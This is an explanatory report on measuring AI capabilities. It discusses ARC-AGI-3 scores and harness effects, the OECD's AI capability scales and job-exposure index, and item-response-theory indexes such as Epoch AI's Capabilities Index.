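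One of the four overall winners was GAUGE, a metacognition test by two researchers at the company Eros Innovation. It checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Humanity's Last Exam measures only whether stated confidence matches accuracy, so a model could accurately report 30% confidence, answer anyway and still count as well calibrated. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models, with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). GAUGE is a useful addition, but it covers only part of one faculty. Turning its results into percentiles would also require giving the same questions to a representative sample of people.

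DeepMind has since used Kaggle to look for weaknesses in more ordinary skills. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that when DeepMind launched the exam in November 2026, it also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for simple tasks that leading models still get wrong.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He does not think that any list of skills can define it. If one person learns to play chess well after 100 games and another needs 10,000, they end up equally skilled, but the quicker learner is more intelligent by this definition. A test of intelligence must therefore present something new and measure how much experience the test taker needs to master it.

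Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the test taker has to work out the rule. The puzzles were meant to be too varied to memorise, but developers can generate huge numbers of similar ones and train models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives evidence that something like this happened. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers in a grid into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although its instructions did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour.

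The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic notions such as objects, gravity and the idea that some things act on purpose. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different in kind.

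A level's score depends on how many actions the AI takes to complete it:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI takes and *h* is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

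Unlike the ten-ability score and DeepMind's framework, ARC-AGI-3 has a baseline that comes from real tests. The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, with ten people per game. It describes the games it kept as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is well below 100% because people who gave up scored zero on the remaining levels, and about half of those who finished a level needed more actions than the median.

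ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models scored 0.5% or less at launch and that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness was part of the problem because it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and brief notes on them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once a game's record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

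GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from a similar difference between harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, which preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long records, raised the score to 99.9%. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with that harness, so preserving its reasoning mattered more than reasoning for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard harness, arguing that it treats all developers' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

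The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing models, but 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. Astra probably outscored the average tester even with the standard harness, since it scored 62.7% on private games that are harder than the public ones on which testers averaged 48%. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

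Actions are only one measure of efficiency, however. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also lists time, computing and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, but the score does not count how much a model computes between moves or what it learned in training. Astra learned each game from less experience than people did, but it cost much more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt.

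Systems built for the puzzles can also do well. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's latest contest scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The foundation separates such entries from general-purpose models because a specialised system's score may reflect its designers' knowledge of the format. Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill through training therefore also applies to his own tests.

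At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that rapid gains on the test would represent real progress toward AGI, Semafor reported. ARC Prize considers Astra's result to be such progress, but still warns that saturating the test does not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, whereas the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals. A new employee has to learn a job in which colleagues change their minds and success is not exactly defined.

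### Whether human categories fit machines

The broad abilities in CHC theory describe how people differ from one another. The theory groups tests together when the same people tend to do well on them, but the same tests may not go together for a language model. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues give some reason for doubt. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for tasks such as judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, although a person who can transcribe a lecture can almost always hear a rhyme. Its 6 out of 10 for auditory processing is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on an untested auditory task. In the speed category, it got all 3 points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none of the 7 points for other tasks. Two models are too few to settle the matter, and statistical studies of many models test it more directly.

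The two frameworks also differ on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval, which together make up 30% of their AGI score. Burnell and colleagues avoid the division between short-term and long-term memory because it describes mechanisms of the human brain that AI systems may not share. They would measure only how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long.

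Even when a category of cognitive ability applies to machines, a test designed for people may not measure it in them. Someone who can repeat ten digits backwards probably has a good working memory, and people with good working memories tend to be better at following complicated arguments. A simple computer program can reverse a million digits but cannot follow an argument. The test works for people because they share certain limits, so a machine without those limits can pass it without having the ability it indicates in a person.

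Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI. They also expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit the taxonomy neatly, and note that some systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lidar (laser ranging). They consider their taxonomy a practical starting point, and they judge what a system accomplishes, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a measure has to begin with them.

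These replies are convincing about what to test. If AGI means matching the human range of abilities, a system that cannot remember yesterday's meeting falls short, whatever the reason. The replies are less convincing as a defence of using ability scores to predict performance on untested tasks, which was a large part of the case for testing abilities rather than disciplines. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have yet to demonstrate the links between faculties and practical work. Researchers could do so by giving the same models both the ability tests and a range of professional tasks, then checking whether a low planning score predicts failure on long projects better than an overall score does.

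The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that AI models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where their answers could be checked automatically during training, while human reasoning is not limited in this way. If so, reasoning is not a single ability in these models, and tests of cognitive abilities would have to measure it separately in each discipline. The paper predates Astra, whose success in unfamiliar games is evidence against the argument, at least for games with fixed rules.

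## Expert ratings of AI: the OECD programme

Many human abilities have no good test that an AI system could take. For instance, few benchmarks cover conversation among several people, where a speaker has to judge when to interrupt. An alternative is to ask experts to rate what AI can do on a common scale. The OECD has worked on this since 2016, now through its AI and the Future of Skills project, which aims to help governments foresee how AI will affect work and education.

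### Whether AI could pass a test for adults

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, a large test of people aged 16 to 65, measures literacy and numeracy with everyday tasks such as finding a fact in an article or reading a chart. In 2016 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the survey's questions. It repeated the exercise in 2021, again with 11 raters, six of them from the first group. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes the second round.

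The raters estimated what AI could do without testing any system. They imagined a research team with $1 million and a year to adapt existing techniques to the survey, then rated how confident they were, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100%, that the resulting system could answer each of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. After completing the questionnaire separately, they saw the group's ratings and discussed their disagreements for four hours. They had a chance to change their ratings, but none of them did.

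The OECD scored each question by counting ratings of 0% and 25% as "no" and ratings of 75% and 100% as "yes", leaving out "maybe" and "don't know". If more than half of the remaining ratings were "yes", it counted the question as one that AI could answer. By this rule, AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016, and about two-thirds of the numeracy questions.

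The literacy result put AI close to adults at Level 3 of the survey's scale. Since 90% of adults are at Level 3 or below, the OECD concluded in its summary that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy. This overstates the result, because the 90% includes everyone at Level 3, whom AI only roughly matched.

### How far the raters disagreed

The literacy score had fairly broad support. At least two-thirds of the raters who gave a definite answer agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. In numeracy, raters reached that level of agreement on only 18 of 56 questions. The numeracy results include ratings from four specialists in mathematical reasoning, among them Dan Hendrycks, whom the OECD added in 2022 because the first 11 raters had disagreed so much. Of the 15 numeracy raters, five thought AI could answer few or none of the questions and four thought it could answer nearly all.

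A majority vote hides this kind of split. If 15 raters voted 8 to 7 in AI's favour on every question, AI would score 100%, but if one vote in favour changed on each question, it would score zero. The numeracy raters were also more confident, with only 12% of their answers being "maybe" or "don't know", compared with 20% in literacy. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether others agreed.

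Most of the disagreement arose because the OECD's raters had different AI systems in mind, whereas graders in GDPval judge the same pair of documents. Some raters imagined a program built for one type of question, such as reading values off a bar chart, and thought a year and $1 million would be plenty to build it. Others imagined a single system that could handle every graph, map, table and picture in the test, along with similar questions from outside it, and thought this would take major breakthroughs.

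The OECD rewrote the instructions for the four specialists, gave them more examples and asked each to describe the system they had in mind. The specialists then agreed about how general the system should be, but their ratings still differed widely. Research on AI and mathematics was moving fast, and some specialists counted the progress they expected during the imaginary year of preparation, while others rated the techniques that existed at the time.

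Some questions also tested an ability that the OECD hadn't meant to measure. In one numeracy task, test-takers count the bottles in a package. The arithmetic is trivial for a computer, but the raters gave AI its lowest score on this question because the packaging hides many of the bottles. Failing it would be evidence of poor vision rather than poor numeracy.

The raters expected AI to be able to answer the whole test by 2026. They were probably right, or nearly so, but once ChatGPT was available, asking experts was no longer the best way to find out, because anyone could give a model the questions. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page lists a July 2023 comparison of GPT with 15-year-old students on PISA, the OECD's international school test.

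### From exams to scales

According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, the project also tried collecting opinions on PISA science questions from a larger pool of experts, relying more on statistics than on discussion.

The OECD then moved from school subjects to jobs, taking 13 practical tasks in six occupations from final exams in German vocational training and from American licensing and certification exams. In two pilot studies, experts judged that AI could handle basic reasoning and language processing but not subtle or physically intricate work. OECD researchers found that these tasks were more concrete than literacy questions but harder to rate, because the descriptions were ambiguous and each task required several abilities. A rating that AI would fail a practical exam does not by itself show which ability is missing.

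The third approach used results from tests that AI systems had taken. The OECD commissioned methods for choosing good benchmarks, sorting them by the ability they measure and combining them into one indicator per ability. This approach became the basis of the current scheme, in which experts interpret test results where they exist and otherwise use their own judgement.

### Nine scales with five levels

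In June 2025 the OECD published the scheme in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. It has nine scales. Six are for mental and social abilities: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three are for vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The companion technical report had 32 authors, and another 25 experts reviewed it. The authors also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

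Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to the full corresponding human ability (level 5). The OECD calls this first version a beta and has invited researchers to criticise it.

The evidence varies greatly between scales. Language has thousands of tests. Researchers divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, and the OECD sampled half of them. For vision, it rated 120 computer-vision applications, placing half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. It also used published research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's responses to rate 32 component skills, such as tracking motion. For social interaction, it had few benchmarks and mostly compared well-known systems with the level descriptions. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark, as the OECD acknowledges.

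The scheme's main advantage is that it can rate abilities without a test. It covers manipulation and robotics, which are missing from all the other programmes described so far because those test only what a system can do on a computer. At level 4 of its social interaction scale, an AI can attract a waiter's attention and notice that a student has stopped paying attention, abilities that no exam question or office document would reveal.

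### Problem solving, level by level

Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist, and Patrick Kyllonen, an expert in educational assessment, wrote the problem-solving scale. The descriptions below condense theirs, and the examples about a village's water supply are invented.

| Level | Problems that AI can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fully specified problems, stated as equations, logical constraints or structured data | given equations for a reservoir's inflow and outflow, calculate when it will be empty |
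| 2 | problems stated in a field's usual concepts, which require reasoning about space, time or change as well as calculation | given an engineer's diagram of the pipes and valves, predict whether the reservoir will overflow, run dry or settle |
| 3 | problems described in everyday language, including social and ethical ones that someone has stated directly | answer a word problem about how long the village's water will last in a dry summer |
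| 4 | problems that the system has to notice for itself in a complex social setting | realise from residents' scattered complaints that a pipe is leaking |
| 5 | unstructured problems that cross several fields, involve people and affect one another | settle a dispute between the village and nearby farmers that involves engineering, law and old grudges |

The levels depend mainly on how much of the problem the system must formulate itself, and much less on how hard it is to solve. Forbus and Kyllonen argue that the remaining difficulty for AI is recognising problems in everyday situations and putting them into a solvable form. The upper levels therefore cover this skill, which exams leave out. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed DAYJOB's case of the patient with supposed Bell's palsy because nobody had told it that the diagnosis was in doubt, which is a level 4 problem.

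But the scale can miss great progress within its lower levels. A mathematical conjecture is a precisely specified problem, so it seems to belong at level 1 or 2 however hard it is to prove. AI models would therefore not move up the scale by solving open problems, as they have since done.

### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, seven months before publishing them:

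| Scale | Level | Systems that the OECD cites |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | planning programs and logic solvers |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | large language models |
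| Vision | 3 | specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots; industrial automation |

The OECD explains that it put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels of the scales and what remained at the upper ones, so ratings of 2 and 3 partly reflect how it built the scales. The levels are also descriptions rather than units, and nothing suggests that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The ratings therefore don't show that AI was about halfway to human ability in every area.

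Two chapters also give slightly different rules for awarding a level. One requires a system to show "most aspects" of the level consistently and reliably, while the other refers to all aspects. A system that falls short in one aspect would reach the level only under the first rule.

### Language models at level 1

The problem-solving rating is a good test of the method because it seems odd today. The level 2 rating is for symbolic AI (programs that follow explicit logical rules, such as those that plan deliveries), while the OECD put language models at level 1. *From PISA to AI*, a June 2025 OECD post about the scheme, attributes this to the models' hallucinations (invented facts) and brittleness. The experts thought that both problems still affected o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had just come out.

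They had a reasonable case, because a planning program that works on one delivery schedule will work on the next, while a language model might solve a problem and then fail on a close variant. Reliability was still a weakness in early 2026, when models in the APEX-Agents tests often passed a task on one try and failed it on another.

The rating is still hard to defend as a measurement. The scale does not specify how many errors a system can make and still count as reliable, so nobody can check the rating by running a test. Level 3 includes word problems like those in standardised mathematics, science and medical exams, and by 2024 the leading models had saturated MMLU, which has many such questions.

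The OECD also treated hallucination differently on different scales. On the language scale, it noted that models hallucinate and reason poorly, but rated them at level 3 because they met most of the other criteria. On the problem-solving scale, it rated them at level 1 because they hallucinate, even though they could do some of what level 3 requires. The OECD concedes this inconsistency and says the scales may need to be harmonised.

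The choice of experts probably mattered too. Qualitative reasoning, which means predicting how something will behave without exact numbers, is one of Forbus's research specialities and also separates level 2 from level 1. A specialist in language models might have drawn the line elsewhere. A rating therefore partly reflects a few people's view of what is fundamental, though this doesn't make the scale wrong, since the OECD chose its authors for their expertise.

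The OECD also relies on a fairly small group of experts. At least five of the 11 people who rated AI on the adult test in 2021 later helped to write the scales. Both people who wrote the problem-solving scale were among five "Critical Friends" whom the OECD thanked for their advice in 2021. The 25 reviewers provide some check on this group, but reviewers who comment on a finished scale have less influence than the people who decide what its levels mean. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

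### The update planned for 2026

The age of the ratings is now a bigger problem than any of these. The OECD left OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition, although both were available when it published the scheme. Since then, the time horizons that METR measures have grown many times over. A current model would almost certainly be rated above level 1 for problem solving.

The OECD planned to release the first update in early 2026. It also planned to recruit a panel of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and survey them every month from 2026. The surveys would cover abilities that no public benchmark measures, so that the OECD would learn early when researchers start to make progress on one of them. Participants at a 2026 workshop would discuss where new tests are needed.

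None of this seems to have appeared yet. In early 2026 the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still listed updating the indicators as a priority for the year and asked for benchmarks and evaluations. By June the project had published its technical report and a study of occupations, but its page listed no new ratings, panel results or workshop report.

The International AI Safety Report, which the OECD and 30 countries support, has had the same trouble keeping up, and began to publish shorter updates because an annual report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that reasoning models went from a recent development to an everyday tool between the report and its first update. A monthly panel would help the OECD keep up, but only if the ratings changed in response to the panel's answers.

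In the longer term, the OECD plans to depend less on expert judgement. It wants to find the levels that lack adequate tests and begin developing tests for them in 2027. The project's staff call the goal "a PISA for AI", by which they mean a standard set of tests from a public body, with results that governments can understand and that do not come from the companies selling the models. The OECD has run PISA for 25 years. But researchers have found the upper-level abilities hardest to test, so the new tests will take time, and the OECD will have to rely on expert ratings until they are ready.

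### Level 5 as a mark of AGI

The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a "possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence". It contrasts this with the highest level in DeepMind's scheme, which requires a system to outperform every human at every task and would be very hard to measure. Governments could use the scales to check a company's claim of AGI and see from the rating for each ability where the system falls short.

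However, level 5 is a higher standard on some scales than on others. For creativity, the examples include designing a fashion style that dominates the market and writing an internationally bestselling autobiography. For language, a system must be able to learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data, and for social interaction it needs an unlimited social memory. No person could do all of this. But one level 5 example for metacognition is finding a file whose name refers to an eclipse and emailing it to a colleague, which most office workers could do.

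The OECD says it has yet to clarify whether each scale compares AI with average people or with experts. Until it does, a system could match a typical adult in every way and still fail to reach level 5 on several scales. The benchmark also includes two scales for physical skills, which makes it stricter than DeepMind's definition of AGI, where physical tasks are optional.

Another difficulty is that each rating describes the best AI in its area, so different ratings can describe different systems. The 2024 ratings combined chatbots, a board-game program and factory robots. Nine specialised systems could in principle each reach level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. To test for AGI, the benchmark would need to explicitly require one system to reach level 5 on all nine scales.

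### Matching the scales to occupations

On 26 May 2026 the OECD published a measure of how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) estimates the level an occupation requires on each of the nine scales and compares it with the level AI has reached to produce a "gap index". The index presumably adds up the shortfalls, so a job that needs level 4 in three abilities where AI is at level 2 would have a gap of 6. A smaller gap means the job is more exposed to AI.

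The study covers about 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives these averages:

| Occupational group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal; educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The gaps are at or near zero for billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers, and among the largest for chief executives, judges, psychiatrists and firefighters. GDPval also includes social workers but tests only their computer work. The OECD's measure covers the whole job, which helps to explain why community and social service appears so well protected.

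The total gap can mislead when one ability is indispensable. If a cook's gap is only 2.5 but comes entirely from handling food, a robot that cannot handle food cannot cook. A lawyer's gap might be larger but consist of small shortfalls on many scales, and AI could still do much of the lawyer's research and drafting. The separate gaps for language, vision, manipulation and the other abilities are therefore more informative than the total.

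The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains that job losses will also depend on costs, regulation and whether organisations adopt AI.

The findings also depend on the AI ratings used. The measure refers to current capabilities, but the OECD appears to have published ratings only for November 2024. If the study used them, it describes AI as it was 18 months earlier. The OECD also found that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Given the progress since 2024, that scenario may be closer to the present than the main results are.

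## Combining many tests into one scale

Measuring AI with exams, blind comparisons, agent tasks and cognitive tests produces dozens of scores for each model. Governments and newspapers usually want one number and a chart of how fast it is rising. The simplest method is to average the percentages, but the average can change a lot even when the models haven't.

The testing company Artificial Analysis published three versions of its main index within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, gives Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the successive versions as 66, 57 and 53, and GPT-6 Astra's as 61, 55 and 53. The company had dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of graduate-level science questions, and added harder tests. The last additions included Terminal-Bench and a test of workflow automation, both areas where Astra does well, and Fable's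 lead disappeared. The company had also stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure in a test of scientific programming. Because of these changes, joining the three versions into one trend would wrongly suggest that Fable had become about a fifth worse in a week.

### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory* (IRT), which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, replaces the percentage with separate estimates of the test taker's ability and each item's difficulty. The chance of success on an item is

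P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose that *a* is 1 and that there are two tests, an easy one with a difficulty of −2 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2:

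| Ability | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% |

A rise in ability from 1 to 2 adds 3 points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one, so a percentage point doesn't measure the same amount of improvement on both. If testers retired the easy test when models reached an ability of 2, the average would drop from 74% to 50%. The generalised mean, which Fourati used to penalise weak abilities, doesn't solve this problem because it is also calculated from percentages.

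Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that AI researchers rarely establish what kind of scale their numbers form. Some scales only rank things, while others also allow comparisons of the distances between them. Claims about the speed of progress need the second kind.

IRT can also compare models that took different tests, if other results link those tests. Suppose again that *a* is 1. Model X scores 88% on test A and 50% on test B, so B is 2 units harder than A. Model Y never took A, but it scores 73% on B and 27% on test C. Y is therefore 1 unit more able than X, and C is 2 units harder than B. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on A and that X would score 12% on C. In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, because real scores don't fit the formula exactly.

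The basic formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the lowest scores and errors in the answer key limit the highest. If testers ignore the errors in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, the formula will underestimate the ability of a system that answers every question correctly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too soon for any one of them to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of its staff took part.

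The index applies the formula to whole benchmarks rather than single questions because many developers publish only total scores. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. They then used a program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. They did not give it release dates or computing power, so the rise they found over time was not built into the method. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

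The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixed the scale by choosing scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. The scale has no maximum, and a model that scores 150 is not 50% more able than one that scores 100.

Epoch AI gives the points meaning by comparing them with METR's time horizons. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. The combined scale therefore predicted performance on long tasks better than a typical single benchmark did.

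Epoch also treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on having the right formula, because a different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. The order of two models that are far apart is therefore more certain than whether two gaps are equal.

The scores below come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra:

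| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, so the four best models were within 1.4 points of each other. Each of their intervals is about 6 points wide, so their order is very uncertain.

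The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by 6 points a year. If each doubling of time horizons corresponds to 5 points, 14 points a year would mean they double about every 4.3 months. This is close to the 4.2 months implied by METR's figures for March 2025 and November 2026. If the trend continued, the next leading model in mid-November 2026 would score about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174.

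The apparent acceleration needs some support from other evidence. When Ho and colleagues tested an automatic method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons provide some support, since they also seem to have begun growing faster in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points. The real gap may be larger, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The index cannot correct for this, because its formula counts higher test scores as greater ability even when they come from training a model to do well on the tests.

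### What one number leaves out

A single score predicts most benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. But some models did better or worse on particular benchmarks than their overall scores implied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Someone who needs a model to read maps would learn more from its results on image tests than from its ECI.

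One number works even less well for comparing AI with people. Most people do well on simple visual puzzles but would be close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Suppose a person scores 95% on the puzzles and 25% on the science questions, and a model scores 10% and 80%. Under the formula, the person's ability is above the difficulty of the puzzles but below that of the science questions, so the puzzles must be easier. The model's scores imply that the puzzles are harder. No choice of abilities and slopes can fit both sets of scores, so there may be no sensible place to mark "human level" on such a scale.

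The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning and covers far from all economically useful work. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give it twice the weight, even with the same questions and answers. For law or history to count as much as mathematics, a programme would have to choose the weights deliberately.

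The same score can also mean different things on two indexes that use the same method. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, describes how Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for a private index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score of 160 on Anthropic's index is not equivalent to 160 on Epoch's.

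### CAISI's pooled scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also places models on one scale with item response theory (IRT). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes the evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI published in May 2026. The evaluation combined IRT with held-out tasks. CAISI also fixed the harness, set a token budget and measured the cost of completing the tasks.

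These controls address a weakness of Epoch's index. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from developers and outside leaderboards, which often use different harnesses. A formula that uses only final scores would treat the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results as a difference in ability, even though it came from a change of harness. CAISI's approach costs more because the evaluator has to run every model itself. Epoch can cover far more models, including old ones that nobody would pay to test again.

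The same DeepSeek model scores 149.2 on Epoch's index. This is slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier, and about 9 points below GPT-5.5, released the day before.

### Whether AI models have a general factor

The ECI assumes that one ability underlies all the scores. Other researchers have tested this assumption with factor analysis, treating each AI model like a person taking a set of tests.

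Studies differ on how many factors explain the variance in AI test scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), who compare this work with their own method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, report that an earlier study led by Burnell found three factors that explained a large part of the variance. The three were interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A study led by Ilić found only one general factor. Ho and colleagues cite a third analysis, by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which used essentially the same data as the ECI and found that two components explained most of the variance. One was close to the ECI itself. The other combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because that profile is common among Claude models.

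The share of variance that a general factor explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the largest component explains this share:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Suppose each test score is the sum of a general part, shared by all the tests, and a part specific to that test, which always has a variance of 1. In a sample that ranges from tiny models to the largest, the general part might have a variance of 9. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.9, and with ten tests the first principal component explains 91% of the variance. Among leading models only, the general part might have a variance of 1. The correlation then falls to 0.5 and the variance explained to 55%, even though the tests and the relation between the abilities are the same.

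A general factor also need not be a form of intelligence. Large cities have more dentists, bakeries and bus routes than small ones, so a factor analysis of cities would find a strong general factor. That factor would be population, and it would not show that dentists and bakeries depend on each other. Computing power may play the same role for AI. Training a model with more computing power usually improves its performance in law, chemistry and programming together, even if the model handles each in a different way. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

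Shared training methods can have a similar effect. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text and copy each other's successful techniques. When many developers adopt a technique, such as training models to reason at length, scores can rise together on many benchmarks. The correlations between benchmarks would then partly reflect when techniques spread through the industry.

Even a very strong general factor would not show that AI has human-like generality, because factor analysis only describes how models differ from one another. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test cannot weaken the factor. A general factor could explain 95% of the variance among a hundred models even if none of them, like GPT-4 and GPT-5, could store long-term memories.

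### Rating questions by what they demand

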